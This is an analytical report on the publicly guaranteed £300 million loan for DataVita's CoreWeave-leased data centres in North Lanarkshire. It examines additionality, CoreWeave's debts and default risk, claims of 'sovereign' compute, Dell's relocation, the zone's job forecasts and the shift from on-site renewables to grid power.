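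The National Wealth Fund's *Impact Framework* (2026) requires "additionality", meaning that the fund's involvement must achieve something that would not have happened without it. The fund could meet this test even if DV1 and DV3 would have been built anyway, provided that its money makes the project bigger or faster. Support can also count if it comes with conditions that improve the project's results, but the fund must then show that the wider sector is short of finance.

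Staff are supposed to compare each deal with what would probably have happened without it. Where evidence about the project is hard to get, they can rely heavily on market conditions. This rule is sensible, since banks don't always put a refusal in writing, but it makes the comparison hard for outsiders to check. The fund says it publishes a factsheet for every investment, with its reasons and the expected effects, but none for DataVita appears to be public yet.

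Some critics think the fund worries too much about this test. *Firing up the fund* (2025), by the left-leaning New Economics Foundation, argues that the fund's predecessor was too narrow and passive. The think tank would rather the fund judged how its investments contribute to national economic goals than proved strict additionality for every deal. By that standard, whether Britain gains from having the data centres matters more than whether DataVita could have found a private loan. The loan might still fail that standard, because CoreWeave can sell the computing power to whichever customers it likes. Ministers would have to show what the UK gets from capacity inside its borders that it doesn't control.

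On the public evidence, the guarantee probably made the loan larger, longer or cheaper than it would otherwise have been. That evidence does not prove that the two data centres depended on the guarantee.

### Subsidy rules and outside scrutiny

Under UK law, a guarantee is a subsidy only if it gives the borrower better terms than it could reasonably expect from the market. The fund's policy is to charge a commercial price that reflects the risk. It offers cheaper terms only in limited circumstances, most likely when a government department covers the difference. If it charged a commercial price for this guarantee, DataVita received no subsidy.

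A commercial price is hard to determine, though. The fund justifies its involvement by arguing that private investors would not supply enough finance on suitable terms, so there may have been no similar private guarantee to compare with. In that case, the fund would have had to estimate the price. Even an error of half a percentage point on £202 million would be about £1 million a year.

The Subsidy Advice Unit, part of the UK's competition regulator, evaluated the Treasury's financial support for the National Wealth Fund in November 2025, nine months before the DataVita loan (Subsidy Advice Unit's *Referral of the proposed subsidy to National Wealth Fund by HM Treasury* (2025)). It did not assess whether the loan guarantee gives DataVita a subsidy, which would depend on the guarantee's terms. Public bodies mostly assess their own subsidies. Fiona Beattie, writing for the law firm Macfarlanes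 in 2026, reports that the government has decided to keep this system and rejected calls for an independent body to review subsidies in advance.

Parliament's main examination of the fund also came before the loan. The House of Commons Treasury Committee published its report, *National Wealth Fund*, in October 2025. The committee's chair, Meg Hillier, said members "remain to be convinced" that the fund would make a meaningful difference to economic growth, according to City AM's *Reeves' National Wealth Fund faces 'very challenging' growth goal*. The Stack's *UK wealth fund's approach to risky tech is "unclear" warn MPs* reports that the committee also found the fund's approach to new technology unclear, because the fund had said it would support both first-of-a-kind technologies and those close to commercial use.

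DataVita is at the safer end of that range. Data centres are a proven technology, but the project's size and dependence on AI demand were unfamiliar to lenders. Neither the committee nor the National Audit Office appears to have examined the guarantee itself. The fund plans to check afterwards whether its investments made the difference it expected, but has warned that their full effects may not appear until the 2030s.

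## CoreWeave's 15-year lease and the progress of construction (August to December 2026)

The August loan depends on rent from one tenant, CoreWeave, which has leased DV3 and the expansion of DV1 for 15 years. CoreWeave's sales are growing very fast, but it loses money and has borrowed heavily. By early December 2026, neither CoreWeave nor its landlord appeared to have announced that the first of the two projects was complete, or that any of CoreWeave's chips were in place.

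### What CoreWeave is renting

DataVita provides the building, power supply and cooling, and CoreWeave installs the computers. CoreWeave plans to use Nvidia's graphics processing units, according to *DataVita Secures £300m Debt Facility for North Lanarkshire Data Center Expansion* (Oladimeji, 2026).

The £300 million pays only for DataVita's part. CoreWeave has to pay for the chips, which cost much more. At a site CoreWeave leases in Chester, Virginia, the landlord's share seems to have been around a fifth of the total cost. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *CoreWeave Chester VA* (2026) that the site has 82 MW of computing and cost $3.1 billion in total, or about $38 million per megawatt. The landlord, Chirisa, raised $200 million to fit out what was reportedly a 27 MW building, or about $7 million per megawatt. The comparison is rough because the two capacity figures don't match.

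The proportions in Lanarkshire look similar, with a £300 million loan beside the £1.5 billion that CoreWeave announced in September 2025. The £1.5 billion may not all go to Chapelhall. Scottish Construction Now's *DataVita and CoreWeave to launch AI infrastructure in Scotland* assigned the whole sum to DataVita's North Lanarkshire campus, but Oladimeji (2025), in *CoreWeave Plans £1.5bn UK AI Data Center Investment*, described it as spending on UK capacity and operations that included a DataVita site.

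The lease is not public, so it is unclear how much of DV1 it covers. The National Wealth Fund described the "full capacity of both" data centres as contracted to CoreWeave, which, taken literally, includes the part of DV1 that was running before the expansion. DataVita was still the largest cloud supplier to the Scottish public sector under a government purchasing scheme in September, according to Scottish Construction Now's *DataVita submits plans for third data centre at Chapelhall*, so CoreWeave has more likely leased only the new space.

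### Capacity and construction

Some sources list DV1 at 24 MW, its capacity before the expansion, and others at 40 MW, the capacity the council has permitted. According to Arab48's *اسكتلندا* (2026), a July investigation by the Guardian put the combined electricity use of DV1 and DV2 at about 25 MW. That equals the sum of their listed capacities, 24 MW and 1 MW, so it is probably not a measurement of their actual use.

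The expansion therefore adds 16 MW. A report reprinted by BeBeez described an older plan for DV1, which was to install about 10,000 graphics processing units in new halls. Newer chips do more work but need more power. SWI Compute (2026), a company planning its own UK site, expects 30 MW to run close to 7,000 of Nvidia's latest Rubin chips. At that rate, 16 MW would run about 3,700.

DataVita has not published DV3's capacity. Data Center Map, an industry directory, lists the plot size and number of storeys but not the capacity. Danny Quinn said in August that every megawatt was contracted, but he did not say how many there were, as Salvador (2026) pointed out in *Dell joins Lanarkshire AI park*.

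The announced budget gives a rough upper estimate of DV3's capacity. The loan and CoreWeave's investment total at most £1.8 billion, which would pay for about 64 MW at the Virginia site's cost per megawatt. Subtracting DV1's extra 16 MW leaves 48 MW for DV3. The real figure is probably lower, because newer chips tend to cost more per megawatt and CoreWeave may spend some of the money elsewhere.

Quinn didn't name the "first facility" that he expected DataVita to complete in 2026. He is more likely to have meant DV1's expansion than DV3, because DV1 was already a working data centre and DataVita had begun planning the expansion years earlier. DataVita was still building DV3 in September.

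On 27 October CoreWeave announced that it had nine data centres in Europe, including some in the UK, but it did not name Chapelhall. It already had two UK sites, in London and near Gatwick, so the announcement is not evidence that Chapelhall was running. DataVita still had until the end of December to meet its target.

Once a building is finished, CoreWeave still has to install, connect and test the racks before the chips can be used, and it often does this in stages. In Copenhagen, for example, it had brought most, but not all, of a planned 22.5 MW into use by late October.

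In November 2025, CoreWeave cut its spending forecast for the year because an outside developer was late in delivering buildings, according to Alpha Spread's summary of its earnings call. A similar delay at Chapelhall would also concern DataVita's lenders, since a tenant usually starts paying full rent only when it can use the space.

### How the rent reaches the lenders

The money to repay the loan comes from CoreWeave's customers, mostly AI companies and large technology firms, which pay for computing, sometimes in advance. CoreWeave uses this income to pay for rent, electricity and staff, and to repay the lenders who financed its chips. DataVita uses the rent to run the building and to pay interest and principal to its own five lenders.

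CoreWeave often borrows for its chips separately, against particular customer contracts. In May 2026 it closed a $3.1 billion loan for equipment serving two contracts. A later $2.6 billion loan allows it to renew the original contracts when they end or lease the equipment to someone else. CoreWeave has not disclosed whether such a loan will fund the Lanarkshire chips, or whether it would pay the rent there before or after it pays the chip lenders. That order could decide whether DataVita gets paid in a bad year.

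The rent should be small by CoreWeave's standards. If DataVita repaid £300 million in equal instalments over 15 years at 7% interest, it would owe about £33 million ($45 million) a year, or about a third of 1% of the revenue CoreWeave expects in 2026. Both the term and the rate are assumptions, and the rent would have to be higher to cover DataVita's other costs. The danger to DataVita is that CoreWeave's other debts could leave it unable to pay the rent.

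### CoreWeave's finances

In November, CoreWeave published its results for the third quarter of 2026:

| July to September | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1,365m | $3,661m |
| Operating income | $52m | $207m |
| Net interest expense | $310m | $846m |
| Net loss | $110m | $709m |

CoreWeave's interest was four times its operating income, which is what remains after running costs and depreciation (the gradual loss in value of its chips and other equipment). Before depreciation, and with some other adjustments, CoreWeave earned $2,256 million, or 2.7 times its interest. So it can pay its interest for now, but it isn't earning enough to also replace its chips as they age.

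CoreWeave owed about $46.9 billion, according to International Business Times' *CoreWeave Stock Soars Nearly 20% After Blowout Third Quarter* (2026). That is about three and a half times the $13.0 billion to $13.3 billion it expects in revenue for the year. It also plans to spend $37 billion to $39 billion on equipment and buildings in 2026, so it needs a lot of outside money to carry out its plans. Executives don't expect an adjusted profit until the first half of 2028, according to Gulf News' *CoreWeave Q3 revenue surges 168%, raises 2026 forecast* (2026).

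CoreWeave currently has ample demand. Gerut (2026), in *CoreWeave CEO Michael Intrator cites 'sold out' capacity*, reported that its capacity was "sold out" a week before the Lanarkshire loan. By the end of September, customers had committed to $132.5 billion of future purchases, provided that CoreWeave delivers the computing. The company raised its prices by 25% in July and by another 10% later in the quarter.

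CoreWeave depends on a few large customers. *Primary documents*, a wiki page, quotes CoreWeave's annual report for 2025, in which the company said its top two customers accounted for about 77% of revenue in 2024 and warned that this concentration was likely to continue. But in November 2025 no customer accounted for more than 35% of future contracted revenue, down from 85% at the start of that year. The Daily Upside's *Is CoreWeave's Tapestry of Debt Unraveling?* puts Meta's commitments at $35 billion through 2032 and OpenAI's at around $22 billion. If either company cut back, CoreWeave would find it hard to replace the income quickly.

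Credit rating agencies place CoreWeave below investment grade, the level at which they consider a borrower fairly safe. S&P affirmed a B+ rating in spring 2026, four steps below that level, and changed its outlook to positive, according to AllMind AI's *CoreWeave outlook revised to positive by S&P, B+ rating affirmed*. Fitch's first rating, in May 2025, was one step higher at BB- (Investing.com's *Fitch awards first-time 'BB-' rating to CoreWeave* (2025)). Both ratings came before the price of CoreWeave's debt fell sharply in the autumn.

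In October, some of CoreWeave's unsecured bonds, which give investors no claim on particular assets, traded at about 79 cents on the dollar and yielded about 16%. Burns (2026) reported in *CoreWeave Debt Tumbles Anew as Korean Neocloud IPO Tanks* that several of the company's chip-backed loans were still worth 98 or 99 cents. Investors evidently trusted the chips and customer contracts much more than the company as a whole.

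On 25 November the price of insuring $100 of CoreWeave's debt against default reached a record of about $13 a year, according to Prior (2026) in the *Foreign Policy Journal*. The article's headline converts this to a 68% risk of default. Such calculations normally cover five years and assume creditors would get back 40% of their money. They also tend to overstate the risk, because sellers of this insurance charge extra for taking on uncertainty.

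The investment research firm Morningstar thought the fears were overblown. It noted in November that CoreWeave had more than $20 billion it could spend soon, according to Asianet Newsable's *CRWV Stock Eyes Best Week Since Nvidia's Stake Reveal*. CoreWeave also expected about $9 billion in customer prepayments and deposits within three months, and said it would not issue unsecured debt at current yields. Even so, Morningstar doesn't expect CoreWeave to generate more cash than it spends before 2033.

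CoreWeave probably won't run out of money in the next year, but the lease runs until about 2041, and the largest commitments to CoreWeave end much sooner. Meta's commitments run through 2032, and Nvidia has promised to buy CoreWeave's unused computing capacity until April 2032. For roughly the last nine years of the lease, CoreWeave's ability to pay the rent will depend largely on business it has yet to win.

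### If CoreWeave failed or asked for a lower rent

The rent might continue even if CoreWeave went bankrupt. The chips earn money only while they have power and cooling, so anyone who took over the business would want to keep its profitable sites open. The short seller Jim Chanos, a critic of the company, calculates that CoreWeave earns $9.2 million a year from each megawatt in use. If the Lanarkshire lease covers 50 MW, the loan payments in the earlier example would be about $0.9 million per megawatt a year. CoreWeave or its chip lenders would have good reason to keep paying that much unless the price of computing had collapsed.

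They might still demand a discount. Suppose DataVita received £43 million a year after running costs and owed its lenders £33 million. It could accept a cut of up to £10 million and still pay them. With a larger cut, it would need money from its owner, HFD Group, or more time from the lenders. If DataVita missed a payment, the three banks could claim on the public guarantee.

The worst outcome for DataVita would be CoreWeave removing its chips and abandoning the lease. US bankruptcy law lets a company abandon a lease and limits what the landlord can claim for future rent. If a British subsidiary signed the lease, UK law would apply, and DataVita might have no claim on the American parent unless the parent had guaranteed the rent. Neither company has published this detail. Even a claim on the parent could be worth little, since S&P Global Ratings' *CoreWeave Inc Assigned B Issuer Credit Rating*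 estimated in 2025 that unsecured bondholders would recover 10% to 30% in a default.

DataVita would then have to find another tenant. Its building would be unusual, because Scotland has only about 50 MW of data centres, according to Friends of the Earth Scotland figures in Yeni Şafak's *Scotland's AI data centers could become top polluter by 2030*. Data Centre Magazine's *What is CoreWeave and DataVita's AI Data Centre Challenge?* reports that shortages of grid equipment also make new sites slow to connect. Other companies do rent this kind of space in the UK. CoreWeave's competitor Nebius leased capacity in Newport in the same week as the Lanarkshire loan, the first such deal in the South Wales growth zone, according to ITPro's *Vantage and Nebius move first in South Wales AI Growth Zone deployment*.

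But Nebius is in the same business as CoreWeave, and a slump that ruined one would probably hurt the other. Much stronger companies can also change their plans, as Microsoft did when it cancelled a UK data centre deal in October. The shortage of sites may not last 15 years either. Developers have proposed 23 data centres in Scotland, which would raise its capacity to 9,100 MW. Quinn is probably right that most speculative Scottish projects will never be built, but even a few would give tenants far more choice.

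### Whether the computers are "sovereign"

The Scottish National Investment Bank, like the National Wealth Fund, says the project adds to the country's "sovereign" capability. People use the word in at least four senses, and the project meets only some of them:

| Test | Buildings | Computers |
|---|---|---|
| Located in the UK | Yes | Yes, once CoreWeave installs them |
| Owned by a UK company | Yes, by DataVita | No, CoreWeave is American |
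| Governed by UK law | Yes | Yes, but US law also applies to CoreWeave |
| Reserved for UK users | No, CoreWeave has leased the space | No reservation announced |

The third test matters mainly for sensitive data. Under the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, American authorities can require American companies to hand over data they control, even if they store it abroad. A UK hospital or government department could therefore keep its data in Lanarkshire and still be partly within the reach of American courts. DataVita's own public-sector cloud services have a better claim to be sovereign on this test because a Scottish company runs them.

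Quinn's case for the project is that "the UK needs its own AI capability, built here and run here". CoreWeave's Mike Mattacola argued in 2025 that the investment would give the country access to the latest technology. A UK location has some value because UK authorities can regulate and inspect a data centre at Chapelhall, and in an emergency Parliament could pass laws about its use. They could not do any of this with a data centre in Virginia. UK customers who must keep data in the country would also have another place to store it.

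The Scottish think tank Common Weal is sceptical of CoreWeave's investments in general. It points out that the company's earlier £1 billion commitment to the UK produced no new data centres, because CoreWeave became a customer of existing ones. The criticism is weaker in Lanarkshire, where DataVita is putting up a new building for CoreWeave, although CoreWeave is again a tenant.

British users would have to compete for the computing power. SWI Compute argues that space in Europe's AI data centres has gone first to the largest technology companies and AI laboratories because they can sign large multi-year contracts, while start-ups struggle to get space. SWI sells to those start-ups, so it has an interest in making this argument, but CoreWeave's customer list is consistent with it. The UK government has a separate Sovereign AI Unit with up to £500 million to support British AI companies, according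 to Computer Weekly's *Scotland gets AI growth zone boost in Lanarkshire*. A company backed by the unit could rent computers at Chapelhall, but would have no known right to priority.

Quinn has also made an economic argument, which suits the project better. In September he said Scotland could become "an exporter of intelligence", and compared data centres with the whisky industry. On that view, it matters little whether the customers are foreign, as long as Scotland gains jobs, investment and tax. The argument is reasonable, but it isn't about sovereignty. The National Wealth Fund could have asked for a share of the computing time for British universities or public services in return for its guarantee, but it has not announced such a condition.

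## Dell's move and the forecast of 3,400 jobs

Scotland will probably gain few new jobs from Dell's move, because the company is moving an existing sales team from Glasgow to a site several miles east. Most of the 3,400 jobs forecast for the whole zone are temporary construction jobs. DataVita and its backers have so far linked about 220 permanent jobs to particular buildings, and 120 of those depend on DV4, which does not yet have planning permission.

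### Dell's existing Scottish team

The UK government announced in the title of its August press release that Dell "establishes Scottish base", and listed "creating high-skilled jobs" among the results. Steve Young of Dell described the move as "our Scottish team moving to Lanarkshire". Neither he nor ministers gave staff numbers, a moving date or a sum of money. Salvador pointed out the same day that Dell had not disclosed any new jobs.

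Dell has had a Scottish base for more than 20 years. It opened its Glasgow business centre in June 2005 and employed over 800 people there by January 2008, according to Property Executive's *Dell logs onto The Walk in Edinburgh* (2008). The staff served companies and public bodies from City Park, a former tobacco factory about a mile from the city centre. Dell also had a small office in Edinburgh at the time.

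The Herald's undated article *Dell boost City Park building* reports that Dell later signed a ten-year lease on 54,518 square feet at City Park, where it had more than 550 staff. The article is probably from the mid-2010s. If so, the lease ran out in about 2025, which would be an ordinary reason for Dell to look for another office.

The team seems to have stayed in Glasgow until at least early 2026. *Citypark Glasgow*, a page by MCR Property, the building's landlord since 2024, lists Dell among the occupiers. *Account Executive 1, Inside Sales (IS2)*, a job advertisement on the recruitment site Built In, offered on-site sales work in Glasgow until the end of March 2026. According to Dell's *Stephen Bosarge*, the director in charge of Scotland runs both field sales, where staff visit customers, and inside sales, where they work by phone and online. The team appears to work mainly in sales,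 though it may include engineers too.

Dell may still add jobs. On its careers page, Dell describes the Glasgow team that sells to small businesses as expanding, though it does not connect this with Lanarkshire. By early December 2026, neither Dell nor its new landlord appeared to have announced that the team had moved in.

### Mercury House and the AI Innovation Park

The AI Innovation Park is part of Strathclyde Business Park, an established office estate at Bellshill, a few miles from Chapelhall. It belongs to HFD Group, which also owns DataVita. Invest Glasgow's *AI Innovation Park (Strathclyde Business Park)*, a page aimed at investors, describes five existing buildings and 13 acres with planning consent for eight more buildings.

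The same page puts the wider business park at over 240 companies and more than 6,300 workers. LoopNet's *Mercury House*, a 2020 letting brochure, already gave both numbers, so these jobs are not a result of the AI Growth Zone.

Mercury House is a three-storey office built in 1998. HFD bought it in November 2024, 14 months before ministers designated the zone, and planned to turn it into serviced offices, according to CoStar News' *HFD buys LondonMetric office for next serviced office scheme* (2024). Another tenant, the Danish hearing aid maker Oticon, agreed to take 20,000 square feet from spring 2026. Scottish Financial News' *Oticon relocates Scottish operations to Strathclyde Business Park* reports that this is 37% of the available space.

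That leaves about 34,000 square feet for Dell and any other tenants, less than two-thirds of what Dell leased at City Park. Either the Scottish team has shrunk or Dell expects fewer people at their desks at the same time. The building's size gives no reason to expect a large expansion.

Invest Glasgow also mentions an unnamed US technology company that was "under offer" to put 500 staff in one of the park's existing buildings. This may well be Dell. The nationality and rough size fit, although 500 people in 34,000 square feet would have 68 square feet each, compared with about 100 at City Park. If so, 500 is the best available estimate of the team moving; otherwise, the park could soon have a second large American tenant.

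### Dell's commercial interest

Dell sells servers and other equipment for AI data centres, so it has a reason to be near organisations that are investing in AI. Young's *Powering AI Infrastructure* described Dell as a supplier to Nscale, a British company that builds and runs AI computing infrastructure. The University of Cambridge's Zenith supercomputer combines Dell equipment with chips from the US company AMD, and in June 2026 the university and both companies announced plans for an AI laboratory (Baldock, 2026, *AMD, Dell and University of Cambridge set SAIL on AI lab*).

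Young expects the Lanarkshire office to help Dell "strengthen relationships across Scotland". The councils, universities and government bodies that use DataVita's older services are the kind of customers Dell wants. CoreWeave could be a much bigger customer, since it has to fill the new space at Chapelhall with servers. But neither company has named Dell as a supplier for Chapelhall, so there is no public evidence linking the office move to an order.

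Five banks and finance companies are lending £300 million to DataVita, while Dell will presumably pay rent to DataVita's owner. The rent will be small by comparison. At the asking price in a 2025 listing on the property site LoopNet, all the space that Oticon isn't taking would cost a little under £1 million a year.

Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, said the investment and Dell's decision were "proof" that growth zones were already helping to reindustrialise Britain. An existing sales team's move to another office is weak evidence of this. The zone may have helped HFD let Mercury House, or even helped keep Dell in Scotland, but Dell has not said it was thinking of leaving.

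### What the 3,400 figure counts

About 800 of the 3,400 jobs that DataVita forecast are in AI and data centres, according to the UK Government's January press release. These are both AI researchers and programmers and the permanent staff who run and maintain the buildings, but ministers gave no separate figures. The other 2,600 or so are construction jobs. Glasgow City of Science and Innovation's *£8bn AI growth zone announced for North Lanarkshire* gives the same split.

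The estimate of 2,600 construction jobs covers data centres, supporting infrastructure and a renewables park. DataVita has since changed its plan for powering the site, so part of the estimate may be out of date. Ministers didn't say whether 2,600 is the peak workforce, the average over the project, or the total number of people who would work there at some point.

The figures for individual buildings are more useful because each applies to a specific project. The National Wealth Fund published an estimate for the two buildings the loan pays for, and Data Centre Review reported the numbers in DataVita's planning application for DV4.

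| Project | Construction | Permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Whole zone, forecast in January | About 2,600 jobs | About 800 jobs |
| DV1 expansion and DV3, financed in August | About 600 jobs | About 100 jobs |
| DV4, proposed in September | 2,650 job-years over two years | 120 jobs |

The three data centres are part of the zone, so the forecast of 3,400 jobs presumably already includes theirs. Together they account for 220 permanent jobs, a little over a quarter of the 800 permanent jobs in the zone. Without DV4, the share falls to an eighth.

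### Jobs and job-years

The construction numbers in the table use different units. A job-year is one person's full-time work for one year, so 2,650 job-years over two years means an average of 1,325 people at work. The number would change as building went on. For example, an average of 900 people might work in the first year, while contractors prepare the ground and put up the frame, and 1,750 in the second, when electricians and pipefitters install the equipment, which would still total 2,650 job-years.

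Many of these people would stay for only part of the project. If each worked there for six months, 5,300 people would have had a job at DV4. A developer could therefore describe the same work as 1,325 jobs, 2,650 job-years or employment for 5,300 people, and the arithmetic would be correct in each case.

The construction jobs are temporary, but DV4's 120 permanent staff would need about 22 years to do as much work as the builders. British economic appraisals often count ten job-years as one permanent job. On that basis, building DV4 is worth 265 permanent jobs, more than twice the number who would work there afterwards. The comparison with DV1 and DV3 is harder because the National Wealth Fund did not say how long its 600 construction jobs would last. If 600 people worked for an average of 18 months, they would do 900 job-years of work.

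The 2,600 construction jobs in the January forecast can hardly be job-years, since DV4 alone would need more than 2,600 job-years. They could be the average number of workers employed during construction. DataVita expects to spend £849.6 million on DV4, or about £320,000 per job-year. At that rate, the £8.2 billion planned for the zone would pay for about 25,600 job-years, enough to employ 2,560 people for ten years.

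That is very close to 2,600, but the match could be a coincidence. Ministers have not published a ten-year construction timetable, and some of the £8.2 billion would buy chips, which are expensive and need few people to install. The calculation suggests that the construction forecast is possible if companies spend the whole £8.2 billion, most of which has no named investor.

### Supported, created and displaced jobs

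In job forecasts, a "created" job is one that did not exist before, while a "supported" job can be an existing one that now depends partly on the project, such as that of an electrician whose employer moves from building a warehouse to building DV3. Some forecasts also count jobs at suppliers and in the shops and cafés where workers spend their wages. DataVita has not published its method, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the 3,400 jobs would be new.

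Politicians have used "support" and "create" as if they meant the same thing. In January the UK Government used both "supporting" and "creating" for the 3,400 jobs in one press release. In August it used "support" for the same figure, while Stephen Flynn, the Scottish economy secretary, called the jobs "new jobs".

A job can also be new to Lanarkshire without being new to Scotland. If Dell moves 500 people from City Park to Bellshill, the 500 jobs North Lanarkshire gains all come from Glasgow. Economists call this displacement. Oticon had been in Hamilton, in South Lanarkshire, for more than 50 years, so its move doesn't even add jobs to Lanarkshire as a whole. North Lanarkshire still benefits, because the workers spend money at its cafés and other businesses, but businesses near the old offices lose that custom.

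This matters for how ministers measure progress towards the 800 permanent jobs. The unnamed American company may bring 500 people to the park, which would make 720 with the 220 at the three data centres. If those 500 had moved from Glasgow, the zone could come close to its target with few extra people in work. Ministers have not proposed counting relocated staff towards the target, but they haven't ruled it out.

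Jobs in Lanarkshire do not necessarily go to people who live there. Bellshill is within easy commuting distance of Glasgow, so Dell's staff can keep their jobs without moving house. Specialist construction crews often travel from one data centre project to the next. Local school leavers are more likely to benefit from the 50 apprenticeships than from any other part of the forecast, although ministers did not reserve them for residents.

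### How many people data centres employ

Scottish Enterprise, the Scottish Government's economic development agency, commissioned the engineering consultancy Frazer-Nash to study very large data centres. According to Head Topics' *SNP Government Backs AI Data Centres Despite Grid Strain Warnings*, a news summary, the consultants found that most of the jobs are in the temporary construction phase. They described on-site staffing as modest and "relatively light touch".

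DataVita's figures show the same pattern. Construction makes up about 86% of the jobs at DV1 and DV3 and, using the average of 1,325 builders, about 92% at DV4. The share for the whole zone is lower, about 76%, probably because the 800 permanent jobs include researchers and programmers who would work elsewhere.

A data centre needs few staff because customers operate the computers remotely. The people on site mainly maintain the power and cooling, replace faulty equipment and guard the building. They work in shifts. A year has 8,760 hours and a full-time employee works about 1,700 of them, so it takes about five people to fill one position day and night. If all 100 permanent staff at DV1 and DV3 worked shifts, about 20 would be on duty at any time.

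Larger data centres also tend to need fewer people per megawatt. Invest Glasgow puts DataVita's project with CoreWeave at 40 MW of computing, which gives about 2.5 permanent jobs per megawatt. DV4 would reportedly have 120 MW, or one job per megawatt. Those two projects would leave about 340 MW of the zone's planned 500 MW to build. At DV4's rate, the remaining data centres would employ 340 people, bringing the zone's total to 560. At the CoreWeave project's rate, the total would be about 1,070.

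The forecast of 800 falls between the two totals, so it is possible. The lower total, 560, seems more likely because most of the remaining capacity would probably be in large buildings like DV4. About 240 jobs would then have to come from AI research, programming, renewable energy or other work in the zone. Even the total of 560 depends on DataVita building all 500 MW.

Scottish Construction Now's *Scotland's planning system 'key to realising data centre investment'* reports a more optimistic forecast for the area, that the £3.9 billion redevelopment of the former Ravenscraig steelworks, also in North Lanarkshire, would support 2,000 long-term jobs. But the forecast comes from a planning consultancy arguing for more data centre investment, and it covers the whole redevelopment, of which a large AI data centre is only one part. DataVita's estimate for DV4 is better evidence about data centres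 themselves. A company seeking planning permission has an incentive to make its job numbers look good, yet DataVita expects only 120 permanent posts from £849.6 million of spending.

The Frazer-Nash study also warned that data centres bring limited direct value to the local economy if operators import the hardware. This is a serious problem in Lanarkshire, because the most expensive equipment will be Nvidia's chips. It recommended building up Scottish suppliers for construction, grid services, operations and maintenance, which could add permanent jobs outside the data centres if those suppliers win contracts. Neither DataVita nor CoreWeave has announced a target for using Scottish suppliers.

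Employment is therefore a weak argument for the loan guarantee. The National Wealth Fund has put £202 million at risk for two buildings that will have about 100 permanent staff, or about £2 million per job. The fund expects to earn a fee and lose nothing, so £2 million isn't what each job costs taxpayers. But ministers who wanted the most permanent jobs would not guarantee a data centre. The better arguments for the guarantee concern computing capacity and what other businesses might do with it.

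### Whether other employers will follow

DataVita says its innovation parks will attract other employers that need to be close to large amounts of computing. Data Centre & Network News' *DataVita's North Lanarkshire site named AI Growth Zone* describes the aim as bringing in new businesses and "hundreds of additional jobs".

The AI Innovation Park would have room for them. Its eight buildings with planning consent would total 490,000 square feet. If companies filled them as densely as Dell once filled its City Park office, the buildings would hold nearly 5,000 people, several times the permanent staff of all the planned data centres. They would hold fewer as laboratories or factories. HFD still has to find tenants, and Invest Glasgow lists the scheme as "pipeline".

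It is less clear why a company would need to be next door to the computers. Data takes a few thousandths of a second to travel the length of Britain by fibre-optic cable, so a programmer in London can use chips at Chapelhall almost as easily as one in Bellshill. Invest Glasgow advertises the park's direct connection to DV1 and DV3 and notes that UCL, a university about 350 miles away in London, already keeps a supercomputer with DataVita. This is good evidence that DataVita can attract research customers, but it also shows that those customers do not need to move nearby.

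Being close to the data centre could help a company that owns equipment there and often needs to work on it, and might help one that moves enormous amounts of data. Such companies are a small minority of the businesses that use AI.

Neither DataVita nor CoreWeave has announced a discount on computing for businesses in the park, so a start-up there would presumably pay the same as one in Bristol. CoreWeave has leased all the new capacity and will decide what to charge for it. DataVita's forecast that power would cost less than 10p per kilowatt-hour was for its data centres, not for offices in Bellshill.

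A better argument is that companies like to be near each other because they can recruit from the same pool of skilled workers, sell to their neighbours and hear about new work. Dell gave a reason of this kind for its move. Such a group of companies could grow even if none of them needed a short cable to DV3. DataVita has also promised a venture fund for start-ups, and Invest Glasgow mentions training that would run from school to employment, but neither the fund nor the training has a published budget.

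The trade body techUK wants ministers to concentrate their AI training and adoption programmes in the growth zones. That might do more for Lanarkshire than new offices, since over 6,300 people already work in the business park and their employers could adopt AI without moving. The £5 million of public money for the zone could pay for some of this, but each employer would get little. The gains might come as higher output or wages instead of extra jobs.

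There is little evidence so far that the zone is attracting employers. Oticon makes hearing aids and appears to have chosen Mercury House before the designation. Dell chose the park after the designation and gave the zone as part of its reason, but it is bringing an existing team. A company hiring new people in Lanarkshire because of the data centres would be much stronger evidence, but none had publicly announced that it was doing so by early December 2026.

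## How the plan for powering the site changed (January to November 2026)

In January 2026 DataVita and UK ministers said that new wind and solar farms on the site would power the Lanarkshire data centres. By November, according to press reports, DataVita planned to take all the electricity from the public grid under a renewable power contract, and perhaps to connect wind and solar farms later. The wind and solar farms that DataVita originally described would have generated less than half of the electricity the finished site, with its full 500 MW of computing, would use in a year.

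### What DataVita and ministers promised in January

The UK Government said in its January press release that the zone's energy would be "drawn from on-site renewables". Ministers told the UK Parliament the same day that this energy would power up to 500 MW of computing.

DataVita was more specific, promising over 1 GW of wind, solar and battery storage on private wires, which carry electricity directly from a generator to a user, bypassing the public grid. The trade publication DCNN reported that the wind and solar farms would generate more energy than the data centres consumed. The power would cost less than 10p per kilowatt-hour, with emissions below 5 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour.

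DataVita planned for the site to have a grid connection, which it needed to export surplus electricity. CMS described both the private wires and a grid connection when ministers designated the zone. The planned source of most of the electricity changed later.

DataVita's figure of 1 GW is the most that the wind and solar farms could produce at once, but the Morning Star gave it as the amount of power the site needs. The government's press release gives a different figure, more than 500 MW of on-site power within four years, and does not explain how this relates to DataVita's.

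### How the wording changed

John Swinney, Scotland's first minister, acknowledged in February that power was still a key issue for the project and that officials were trying to secure a fast grid connection. Arab48 reports this, citing correspondence the Guardian obtained through freedom of information requests.

The Guardian published its investigation in July. According to Prolific North's *£8.2bn Scottish datacentre development running out of steam?*, the documents suggest that the government and the developers privately acknowledged an "issue" with "power provision" while still promising on-site renewables in public. The phrase is too vague to prove that anyone knew the plan would fail, and may refer only to the wait for a grid connection. But the power supply was less settled than the January announcements implied.

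By July DataVita was describing a plan for 800 MW of wind and 400 MW of solar. *Big Tech and the Myths of the Green Data Centre* (McCail, 2026) quotes the Guardian reporter Aisha Down as saying that the wind farms would have more than one and a half times the output of Whitelee, the UK's largest onshore wind farm, which covers an area half the size of Bristol.

Finding the land would have been hard. Estimates seen by the Guardian put the area needed at 40 to 100 square kilometres, while DataVita's planning applications in Lanarkshire covered about two. Even the whole 9,000-acre zone is about 36 square kilometres. Farmers can still graze animals between turbines, and DataVita could have run private wires to wind farms further away, but those would not have been "on-site".

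DataVita told the Guardian in July that it still intended to use new renewable generation and private power lines, alongside a grid connection. It said this depended on final commercial agreements, planning permission and other approvals. None of those conditions appears in DCNN's account of the January announcement.

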